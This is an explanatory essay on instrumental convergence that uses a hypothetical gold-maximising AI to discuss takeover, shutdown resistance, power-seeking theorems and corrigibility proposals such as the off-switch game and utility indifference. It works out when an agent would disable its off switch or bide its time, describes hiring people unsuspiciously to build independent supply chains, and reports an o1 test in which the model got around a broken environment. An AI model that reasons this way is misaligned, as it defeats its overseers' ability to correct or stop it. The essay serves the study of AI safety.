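The agent spends very little of its time on gold itself. It builds power stations, mills, rockets and computers, because each will later bring in more gold than the agent gave up by building it. Resource acquisition is an instrumental goal, and a machine whose goal was to make paperclips or prove the Riemann hypothesis would have reason to build much the same things.

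In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro called such tendencies "basic AI drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. People fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with no society around it could still seek more than modest resources. It would have no use for the status, mates and influence that motivate much human accumulation. But with mature technology, he says, matter and energy can serve almost any goal, because a machine can use them to think faster and for longer, keep backups and build defences.

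Bostrom also expects resources to become much easier to gather. The crucial invention would be a self-replicating spacecraft, which lands somewhere, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. With one successful launch, a machine could gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe. Even a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet would have reason to do this, because it could use distant matter to guard the planet and to build computers that worked out how to arrange it better. He thinks this could continue indefinitely, even if each addition helped less than the one before, because additions would keep getting easier to obtain.

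In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the result "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, notes for the same reading group on his book, explains the term as an AI redirecting most resources to infrastructure at people's expense. In the earlier example of human brains in jars, the way the machine met its goal was horrifying. Here the goal could be harmless, such as a pile of gold or a proof about prime numbers, but the machinery for achieving it takes up the planet.

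A forum post, *Prediction*, argues that a maximiser would probably make none of its product for a very long time. The machine always has to divide its resources between making its product and improving its own intelligence. If it starts production too early, it wastes material on a poor plan and risks losing to a cleverer rival, so it builds computers first. The post predicts that any uncontrollable AI without a deadline would turn the Earth into a giant computer, and that the heat alone would make life nearly impossible.

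Readers of the post doubted the details. One pointed out that a solid sphere is the worst shape for shedding heat, so computers would do better in orbit around the Sun. Another argued that intelligence has limited uses, since no amount of it will beat a chess master from a bad enough starting position, and expected a giant factory rather than a giant computer. A factory would be no better for people, but it seems more likely for a gold maximiser because gold is heavy and scattered thinly through rock. Past some point, more thinking won't grind the rock any faster.

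### What the story assumes

The argument so far relies on four assumptions: the agent has a single goal without limit, cares about the distant future, can overcome human opposition, and has no rival able to stop it.

Most goals have a limit, unlike the one in the first assumption. In the exchange about gold ingots, somebody objected that the best way to get a sandwich is to go to a sandwich shop, and that harnessing the Sun first wouldn't be a better plan. Another participant replied that a machine would need to take over the universe to be absolutely certain of getting the sandwich. The objector then asked for the sandwich quickly, which would leave no time to take over the universe. Whether a limited goal is safe is a hard question, but the gold maximiser's story doesn't depend on the answer, because its goal has no limit.

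The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the reading-group notes, thinks that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal comes from somewhere else. Human despots got their desire for power from natural selection, so he sees no reason to expect a clever machine to want to rule anybody. He accepts that a villain might deliberately build murderous robots, but thinks the villain would need genius, loyal accomplices and a great deal of luck.

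Pinker's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that all intelligent things crave power. It doesn't apply to the gold maximiser, which has no interest in ruling and takes control of a continent only to mine its gold. Pinker's premise, that intelligence doesn't supply its own goals, is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The company that builds the agent means no harm and only wants more gold.

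One reader of the notes thought Pinker had partly reached a better objection, that no sensible designer would build a mind around a single goal. The economist Herbert Simon observed that people pursue many goals and settle for good-enough answers. Another reader thought nobody would pay for the electricity to run a machine that never stopped optimising. A third replied that human minds are messy because they evolved, and that a designer starting from scratch could give a machine a single goal.

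Yudkowsky has argued that commercial pressure favours persistent AI systems. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines an OpenAI system that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He also describes a security test of OpenAI's model o1 in which the computer it was meant to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control interface and started a new copy of the target with a command that revealed the answer.

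The test is decent evidence that training on hard problems produces systems that work around obstacles, but much weaker evidence that it produces systems with unlimited goals. The model was searching for one answer, and Yudkowsky doesn't report that it went on gathering anything after finding it.

A long horizon matters because the agent has to put off getting gold now in order to get more later. Economists describe impatience with a discount rate. At 5% a year, compounded continuously, a tonne of gold that arrives in 200 years counts for as much as 45 grams today. One might think that such an agent would eventually lose interest in expanding. Bostrom shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose a spacecraft launched at time t costs C and brings back B after a delay d, and the discount rate is r. Seen from today, the launch is worth

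e<sup>−rt</sup> × (B × e<sup>−rd</sup> − C)

The factor outside the bracket shrinks the costs and benefits of a distant launch equally, so it can't make a worthwhile launch worthless. If the agent is impatient enough or the trip long enough, the factor inside the bracket makes the launch not worth making at any date. A sufficiently impatient gold maximiser would strip the nearest mines and never build a spacecraft. *Prediction* responds to a similar point by arguing that the visible universe outweighs the Earth so heavily that some delay would be worthwhile even at a high discount rate.

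However, an impatient agent is not obviously safer. It has less reason to spend a century building rockets, but it also has less reason to be careful with the ground people live on.

### Could people still pull the plug?

The third assumption, that the agent can overcome opposition, is the one today's machines are furthest from meeting. Live Science's opinion article *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* points out that AI depends on electricity, cooling, specialised chips, technicians and long supply chains, all of them fragile. In most cases, cutting the power stops the machine. The article adds that a superintelligence might recognise that it depends on people and that destroying its industrial support would be self-defeating.

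A gold maximiser would probably see that, but it would conclude that it should replace the technicians before doing anything to upset them. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence to arrange for its own factories and supply chains, at first by hiring people for small jobs that arouse no suspicion. The dependence that Live Science describes is a real protection, but only until robots can take over the work, and neither side establishes how soon that could happen.

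The lack of a rival matters because an agent surrounded by equals can't simply take what it wants. Bostrom concedes that a latecomer may find that others have already claimed all the resources. He also thinks a superintelligence unsure whether others exist would face strategic problems that nobody fully understands, and that these could create important exceptions to his argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI would rather share the universe with as few others as possible, so it would have an urgent reason to stop people from building a competitor. They think a coalition of superintelligences would treat newcomers the same way, since it would have to divide the resources again for each new member. *Prediction* adds that any balance between such machines would be unstable, because whichever had the most computing power could use it to gain still more. This argument may be right,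 but it assumes that a small lead grows into an unbeatable one. If each extra computer helps less than the last, or if a defender has the advantage, several powerful machines could hold each other in check.

### Would the agent trust a stronger one?

In *AI and the paperclip problem*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) suggests that a paperclip maximiser might choose not to seek power because it would face the same problem as its makers.

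Gans starts from a "jungle" model by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. Standard models assume that everyone gains by taking part in a market, but in the jungle a stronger agent can take things from a weaker one. An agent must still gather and use resources to gain power. Gans adds an assumption from computer scientists that an AI improves itself by rewriting its code and so becomes a new AI. To gain power, the paperclip maximiser would have to switch on an AI devoted to gaining power. That AI would be stronger than the one that made it, and might turn against its maker. A superintelligence would understand this danger better than anyone and leave the new AI switched off.

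Gans acknowledges that the argument fails if an AI can improve without rewriting itself, or if it can solve the control problem with perfect confidence. But the argument can fail with far less confidence than that. Suppose a cautious gold maximiser could get all 200,000 tonnes of gold already mined. If it built a stronger successor, it could get the 26 billion tonnes in the crust if the successor stayed loyal, and nothing if the successor betrayed it. An agent that ranks plans by the average amount of gold they yield would build the successor if the chance of loyalty were better than about 1 in 130,000. Gans's conclusion therefore requires an agent that dislikes risk, which isn't part of the goal "as much gold as possible".

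Gans separates getting better at making paperclips, which nobody minds, from getting more powerful, which leads to disaster. But the two are hard to separate for a mining agent. An agent with ten million digging machines and the power stations to run them would be very powerful, even if it had built them only to dig.

His argument does give the agent a reason to wait. If a year of study would greatly improve the odds that its successor will be loyal, the agent should usually wait, because the gold lost to the delay is small compared with the billions of tonnes at stake. Waiting would at least give people more time to notice what the agent was.

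### Why not leave the Earth alone?

The gold on Earth is a tiny part of the gold in the universe, so perhaps the agent would go elsewhere. The commentator Oliver Kornetzke (2026) makes a similar argument against fears of extermination in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*. Even if a superintelligence had goals incompatible with ours and saw people as a threat, he argues, it could negotiate, deter them or make itself indispensable. If the Earth became a problem, it could leave, since the Solar System is full of asteroids, planets and moons.

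Soares had answered this in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI would take both the asteroids and the Earth, as long as each yielded more than it took to collect. It might also kill people without touching them. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors to catch all of its energy, the Earth would freeze. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a serious competitor, so Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to get rid of them than to guard against them forever.

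Soares also suggests that the AI might burn living things as fuel. He recalls that a square metre of living matter holds about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. This is the weakest of his reasons, because all the living matter on Earth holds only about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in a day or two, and an agent able to surround the Sun would gain very little by burning it.

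In his essay on the Sun, Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the sky as seen from the Sun. To spare the Earth, the agent would have to leave a gap in its solar collectors and give up that fraction of its energy. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault is about $77. Yudkowsky remarks that Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to send anyone $77.

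Perhaps people could trade for the sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have known that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

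The example assumes that both countries continue to exist, and it doesn't show that Freedonia gains more from trading with Sylvania than from taking its land. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate, and owners sent many to the glue factory. A gold maximiser would similarly compare what people could offer in exchange for the sunlight they use with the gold it could make by using that sunlight itself.

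Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that Soares should also put numbers on what an AI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. With so little at stake, he argued, even a faint preference for keeping people alive would be enough for the AI to spare them. He put a trillionth of humanity's income at $100 a year. Human societies spend much more than that on things such as preserving the environment and respecting gods that most of them doubt exist.

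Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, but he thought war between AIs was a more likely cause than complete indifference. An AI fighting an equal may have to seize everything within reach, because a lead of a few days could decide who gets most of the universe. A rival might prevent the gold maximiser's conquest or make it more brutal.

Soares replied that he had only meant to show what a completely indifferent AI would do. He thought it moderately likely that a real one would care slightly about something like people, but he expected it to remake them to suit its own tastes, which he counted as killing them. Another commenter first estimated a 50% chance that a hostile takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered that to about 20%. These are guesses, and they differ mainly over how much a real AI would care.

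Yudkowsky's and Soares's replies seem right about the gold maximiser, because it doesn't care about people at all. Leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up a tiny fraction of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the 26 billion tonnes of gold in the Earth's crust is about 12 tonnes. An agent with even a slight fondness for people might give up that much gold, but the gold maximiser would take it.

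## The off switch: why the gold maximiser would resist, and designs that might not

In a radio talk in 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep clever machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A machine that values only gold would have a reason to object, because it cannot collect gold while it is off. This is true even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival, though some people have since argued that a machine would have no reason to object without such programming.

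### What a shutdown costs in gold

Suppose the gold maximiser will collect 1,000,000 tonnes if it keeps running, but only 1,000 tonnes if the company switches it off early. It thinks the chance of an early shutdown is 50%. If it does nothing about this, it can expect

0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500,500 tonnes

For 10 tonnes of gold, it could hire lawyers or hide a backup copy of itself, and so cut the chance of a shutdown to 1%. It could then expect

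0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 − 10 = 990,000 tonnes

The agent picks the plan it expects to produce more gold, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point about a household robot: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

The agent would help the company replace it with a newer machine that had the same goal and would collect 1,200,000 tonnes of gold, so its resistance to shutdown does not come from fear of death. For the reason Häggström gave, it would resist a change of goal about as hard as a shutdown, even though it would survive the change.

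A shutdown costs the agent 999,000 tonnes, so resistance is worthwhile whenever

reduction in the chance of a shutdown × 999,000 > cost of resisting, in tonnes

The agent would give up as much as 489,510 tonnes of gold to cut its chance of being switched off from 50% to 1%. If resisting uses up 10 tonnes, lowering that chance by about one in 100,000 is enough to make it worthwhile.

The same calculation can also favour leaving the switch alone. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Resisting shutdown can likewise be useful if it succeeds but not worth attempting. Suppose the company switches off a well-behaved agent only 5% of the time.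 The agent can then expect 950,050 tonnes from behaving well. An attempt to disable the switch would succeed 90% of the time, but if it failed, the company would notice and switch the agent off at once. The agent can therefore expect only 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 900,100 tonnes from an attempt, so it leaves the switch alone.

The gold maximiser would try to interfere with its off switch if the chance of success rose above 95%, so an agent that leaves its switch alone may only be waiting for a better chance.

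### From one goal to most goals

Nobody plans to build a gold maximiser, so it matters more whether machines with other goals would also resist being switched off. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that most would. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a similar claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Turner and colleagues used a standard model called a Markov decision process. It has a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They kept the states and actions fixed and asked which actions would be optimal under different rewards.

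A small example shows how the argument works. An agent can either switch itself off for good or stay on and settle permanently in a mine, a library or a garden. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states, and the agent always chooses the state with reward 4. In 6 of the 24 arrangements that is the off state, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. With a thousand places to settle instead of three, staying on would be better in 1,000 of every 1,001 arrangements.

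This is roughly what Turner and colleagues mean by "most reward functions". They take a reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many arrangements favour each set of options. If one action leads to a larger set of options that contains a copy of the smaller set, then swapping some rewards turns each arrangement that favours the smaller set into a different one that favours the larger set. At least as many arrangements therefore favour the larger set as the smaller one. The general theorem doesn't specify the size of the majority.

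They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the off state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in the better of two states gets 2/3, and one that can choose the best of ten gets 10/11. In this sense, staying on usually gives an agent more power than switching off.

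Their result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an endless future, so rewards collected along the way stop mattering. Such an agent tends not to settle permanently in any given state, so it tends to avoid the off state, which it could never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score. By contrast, an agent that cared only about its next state would gain nothing from options further ahead.

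Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only optimal policies in finite worlds, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and often see only part of their surroundings. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense. The proof also counts every shuffle once, even though designers try to choose good rewards.

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal or see everything. They needed only a system that people could point at different outcomes by changing a setting such as its reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another extension, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, to goals that an agent learns in training. They argue that if many goals fit the agent's training equally well, the goal it learns will probably lead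 it to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

*The Veto Variable* says it is still an open question whether today's most advanced systems treat shutdown as a cost. Only experiments on real models can settle it. The paper adds that Turner himself has argued that trained systems don't optimise reward.

### Thorstad's case against the theorems

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that people have drawn far too much from these proofs. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He says that to show AI threatens humanity, one would have to show that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower people permanently.

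He doesn't think the theorems come close. In Turner's sense, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, whether those are saving the whales or drinking green tea. Avoiding shutdown is also different from seeking to disempower people. A tendency to avoid shutdown explains why a machine already bent on disaster would be hard to stop, but not why it would be bent on disaster.

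Thorstad then attacks the counting. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can wander through but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. In the example with the mine, the library and the garden, a Dreamland of nine states would contain the highest reward in nine out of twelve arrangements.

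If agents would go in, designers have an easy substitute for the off switch. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would see that one sheep-counting state is much like another, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. This seems to be a weakness in the counting argument. Describing the library and the garden as a single state would reduce the majority for staying on from three-quarters to two-thirds, without any change in the agent.

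The gold maximiser would stay out of Dreamland, however many states Dreamland had, because none of them would contain more gold. It resists being switched off because of the earlier calculation, which doesn't involve counting states.

Thorstad's remaining objection is to the shuffling of rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and swapping the numbers produces a man who prefers robbery. With blackmail and murder added to the list, most shuffles favour a crime, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one, because his values didn't come from a shuffle. He thinks a superintelligence with an imperfect capacity for moral learning and imperfect training data could still reliably conclude that being shut down was better than disempowering humanity.

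Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems include almost nothing about the people who design the agent, so they may show only that designers should use some judgement. Thorstad also objects that the theorems model an agent wise enough to overpower humanity yet too simple to consider reasons not to. This objection resembles Müller and Cannon's complaint about the two meanings of intelligence.

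But Thorstad accepts the part of the argument that applies to the gold maximiser. Discussing an older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, he agrees that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly. He says he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He disagrees about how likely anyone is to build such an agent.

Thorstad relies partly on language models to answer that question. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it answered that it would not, because of the harm. This is weak evidence of what a system would do, since a deceptive system would give the same answer.

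He seems right that the theorems don't make resistance probable in a trained system. They are more useful as an answer to people who think a machine would resist only if somebody gave it a survival instinct. An agent can have reason to avoid shutdown because being off would prevent it from achieving its goal.

### What randomly chosen desires favour

Thorstad objects to treating an agent's values as if they were drawn at random. Gallow grants that assumption but argues that much less follows from it than Bostrom thought. He spreads probability evenly over all the desires a superintelligence could have, then asks which choices those desires would favour.

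Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is biased towards plans that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, gathering resources or improving itself. The three biases may also be slight, because an agent with ten options counts as biased towards one of them if its chance of picking that option is anything above 10%.

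One of his results seems to contradict Turner and colleagues. For any two complete plans, random desires are as likely to favour the first as the second. The example with four states shows how both results can be true. The agent can switch off or settle in the mine, the library or the garden. Each of these four plans is best in a quarter of the arrangements, so any two are evenly matched. But three of them begin with staying on, so staying on is the best first step in three quarters of the arrangements, and the first step is what matters to somebody trying to switch the agent off.

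Gallow's bias towards more choices partly captures this, but he points out that it isn't the same as a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either quit safely or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan starts with quitting, while many start with roulette, so an agent that picks a whole plan in advance according to random desires will probably play.

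Real goals are less random than Gallow assumes. Under Gallow's assumption, knowing how much an agent likes one possible world doesn't help predict how much it would like any other, even a very similar one. But the gold maximiser gives nearly equal scores to worlds with nearly equal amounts of gold, and any goal that people would bother to give a machine would have some similar pattern. People can therefore learn much more about whether a machine would resist from its goal than from either set of proofs.

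### The off-switch game

If the goal causes the resistance, designers could try a different one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is.

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or press the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this as a game in which chance picks U at the start and only the person learns its value.

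Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. If it acts at once, it can expect

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

If it waits, a sensible person will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so the robot can expect

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is better by 6, so the robot has a good reason to leave the switch working.

The same reasoning works for any beliefs the robot might have, as long as the person chooses correctly. When the robot waits, the outcome is worth U if U is positive and 0 otherwise, which mathematicians write as max(U, 0). This can never be less than U or less than 0, so its average can't be less than the average of either:

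E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If the robot believes the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better. The person's decision gives the robot free information, and free information can't make a good decision-maker worse off on average.

The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone only if the person would press it because the action is bad. If a coin toss decided whether the robot could go ahead, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the robot would do better to act at once. So it would have a reason to protect itself from a random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, but not from its owner.

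The gold maximiser would treat an owner trying to switch it off as a mere hazard, like lightning. The attempt may show that people hate what the agent is doing, but the agent can't learn from it how to get more gold.

### Russell's answer to Midas

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their game as a small case of what Russell, a co-author, now calls an assistance game. In such a game, a person and a machine share one objective, which is whatever the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, and the machine learns about it from what the person says and does.

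Russell uses Midas as a warning about the usual way of building AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. In an assistance game, the machine would treat Midas's wish as evidence of what he wants rather than as its objective. A machine that had watched people eat dinner and hug their children could turn his statues to gold, leave his bread alone and ask him about anything it was unsure of. If it started turning the bread to gold anyway and Midas shouted at it to stop, the shout would be further evidence of what he wants, so the machine would have reason to obey.

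Loosemore's more general argument failed because a machine could learn that its programmers meant something else and still have no reason to act on it. The machine in an assistance game has one, because its objective refers to what people want. Its designers also don't have to list every judgement that Yudkowsky thought a safe wish would need.

They do have to tell it how to work out people's wishes from their behaviour, and that is hard too. Someone who buys cigarettes every day may badly want to quit. A machine that assumes people always do what they most want will keep supplying cigarettes.

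### When the robot stops deferring

The robot has less reason to wait when it is more confident or when the person makes more mistakes. The table uses the same payoffs of +10 and −20, and assumes the person is as likely to stop a good action as to allow a bad one.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Error rate above which the robot does better by acting |
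|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 70% confident should wait even for someone who gets nearly half of these decisions wrong. At 99%, it should override anyone who is wrong more than about one time in fifty, which probably includes most people. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch.

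Sometimes the robot should override the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Δ is what the robot gains by waiting instead of taking the better of its other two choices. The bell curve has mean μ and variance σ², so a larger σ² means the robot is less certain. The person allows an action worth U with probability π(U), and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's judgement, and the second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

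Designers might deliberately keep the robot unsure of itself. In the examples that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked through, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A company that sells robots would therefore have a commercial reason to make them so confident that they might resist being switched off.

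Yudkowsky raised a deeper objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to find out, and it can learn by reading books, watching people or questioning them, as well as from the off switch. As it learns, it moves down the table. Once it has learned everything it can, it will act on its best estimate and treat a press of the switch as a mistake.

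Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this. In their model, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch first, then learn what it needs to know and decide whether to act.

If the robot has learned correctly, its refusal to stop may do no harm. But suppose its designers assumed that a mining company cared only about how much gold it got, and forgot that it might also want a clean river. No evidence could then teach the robot that the company cares about the river, because the designers left out that possibility. If somebody tried to switch the robot off as the water turned orange, a sufficiently confident robot would conclude that the person had misjudged how much gold was at stake.

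The objection shows that uncertainty can't guarantee a working off switch forever. The design can still be useful, because a robot that defers for its first few years gives people time to notice that it doesn't account for rivers. But they would have to correct it during that time, and the mistake might not show until the robot was already confident.

### Paying the agent to accept a shutdown

Another approach keeps the agent's goal and removes its reason to resist. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues published a paper on corrigibility, the property of allowing oneself to be corrected or switched off. They examined a method called utility indifference, which adds a bonus to the agent's score when somebody switches it off, exactly making up for what it loses.

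For the gold maximiser, the bonus would be worth 999,000 tonnes. No gold changes hands, because the bonus exists only in the formula that the agent uses to rank outcomes. With a 50% chance of a shutdown, it can now expect a score of

0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × (1,000 + 999,000) = 1,000,000

If it spends 10 tonnes on resisting, its score drops to 999,990, so it doesn't resist.

The bonus has to change with the agent's prospects. If the agent could collect 1,000,000 tonnes by staying on, and a flood in the mine cuts that to 600,000, a bonus set before the flood makes a shutdown much more attractive than carrying on. The agent might then press the switch itself or frighten somebody into pressing it.

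Even a perfectly calculated bonus has a serious flaw, because it leaves the agent indifferent to losing the switch as well as to being switched off. Suppose the cable to the switch runs through a seam of ore, and digging around it would yield one gram less gold. The agent would cut the cable. For the same reason, it wouldn't bother to fit off switches to the machines it builds. Soares and his colleagues recognised this problem and left it open.

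### Leaving some choices unranked

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent with incomplete preferences, meaning that it doesn't rank every pair of outcomes. It prefers the future with more gold if it shuts down at the same time in both, but it has no preference between futures in which it shuts down at different times.

This differs from indifference. If somebody is indifferent between two identical banknotes, an extra penny with one of them settles the choice. But an extra penny a year probably won't settle the choice for somebody who can't decide between careers in law and music. That person has no preference between the careers, and a small improvement to one doesn't create a preference.

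The gold maximiser's original choice shows how this could work. Spending 10 tonnes on resisting would leave it with 990 tonnes instead of 1,000 if it shuts down early anyway, and with 999,990 instead of 1,000,000 if it keeps running. The only advantage of resisting was a better chance of running longer, and Thornley's agent has no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. It therefore keeps its 10 tonnes, and nobody has to calculate a bonus.

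Nobody yet knows whether training can reliably produce such preferences in a powerful general system. Thornley and his colleagues have trained simple agents in small grid worlds to choose at random between shorter and longer runs, and to do well in whichever they choose. Critics worry that a more capable agent would fill in the gaps in its preferences, because gaps can lead to bad trades. An agent might swap a short future for a long one, then swap the long one for a short one slightly worse than the first. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and never accepting anything worse.

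Even if the preferences last, they don't give the agent a reason to keep its off switch working. Thornley's agent won't spend resources to avoid a shutdown, but it might still cut the switch's cable to save a gram of gold.

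## An order for one tonne: whether limiting the goal is enough

Another way to repair the gold maximiser is to ask it for less. Suppose the mining company orders one tonne of gold instead of as much as possible. The agent scores 1 if it delivers at least a tonne and 0 otherwise. Extra gold adds nothing to the score, so the agent seems to have no reason to consume the rest of the planet.

But the agent can never be certain that it has delivered a full tonne. If its chance of success is p, its expected score is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. An agent that maximises its expected score will therefore make success as probable as it can, and it can nearly always do something more to raise that probability slightly.

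### After the gold arrives

Suppose the agent has delivered the gold, weighed it, and is 99.9% certain that there is a full tonne. In the remaining one case in a thousand, the scales were wrong or some of the bars have tungsten inside. A second check would catch nine in ten of these mistakes, and the agent could then make up the shortage. Its chance of success would become

0.999 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.9999

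Checking raises the probability of success only because the agent can act on what it finds. A second check adds only 0.09 percentage points, but stopping adds nothing, so the agent checks again. A third check of the same quality would bring the probability to 99.999%.

Backup stocks work even better. If each tonne independently has a one in a thousand chance of being short or fake, two tonnes will both fail one time in a million, and three will all fail one time in a billion. The chance of success with n tonnes is 1 − 10<sup>−3n</sup>, which never reaches 1, so one more tonne always helps a little. If the order is to keep a tonne in the company's vault, theft is also a risk, so the agent has a reason to hire guards and to stay switched on.

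Bostrom makes this argument about an AI that has to produce a million paperclips. The philosopher John Danaher quotes his reasoning in a 2014 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A sensible agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, so the AI keeps making paperclips "all appearances notwithstanding". It might also build an enormous computer to look for obscure ways in which it could have miscounted. Asking for a number within a range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million, doesn't help, because the AI still can't be certain it has succeeded. Danaher doesn't know what to make of this, because Bostrom seems to count the risk as significant however far-fetched the possibilities become, but Danaher allows that Bostrom may be right.

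Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses the same reasoning to explain part of the flood in *Fantasia*. The broom gets no extra points for extra water, but even when it is 99.9% certain that the cauldron is full, it can still fetch another pail in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares adds that a system with a limited task might have parts with unlimited tasks, such as a process that keeps trying to improve its use of memory.

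The argument shows that the agent has a reason to continue, but not that it has a reason to do anything drastic. Once the agent is 99.99% certain that it has its tonne, no plan can add more than 0.0001 to its score. Suppose it considers disarming the whole town so that nobody can rob the vault. If there is even a 1% chance that the townspeople fight back and take the gold, the expected loss is far larger than any possible gain, and the agent would do better to buy a stronger lock. An agent that wants unlimited gold might accept the same 1% risk, because it has much more to gain. The risk no longer deters the limited agent if it is powerful enough to be almost sure of beating everyone.

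### A price on effort, or a deadline

The company could make the agent stop by penalising effort. Suppose it subtracts 0.0001 from the score for every hour of work, and a check takes two hours, so each check lowers the score by 0.0002. The second check adds 0.0009, so the agent does it. The third would add only 0.00009, so the agent stops at 99.99%. Bostrom's argument no longer applies, because carrying on would now lower the agent's score.

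The charge also affects how the agent gets the gold. If buying it honestly takes 200 hours and works 99.9% of the time, the score is 0.999 − 0.02 = 0.979. If stealing it takes 20 hours and works 99% of the time, the score is 0.99 − 0.002 = 0.988. So the agent steals the gold, which it wouldn't have done without the charge. If the company counts only the agent's own hours, the agent can also reduce the charge by getting other people or machines to do the work.

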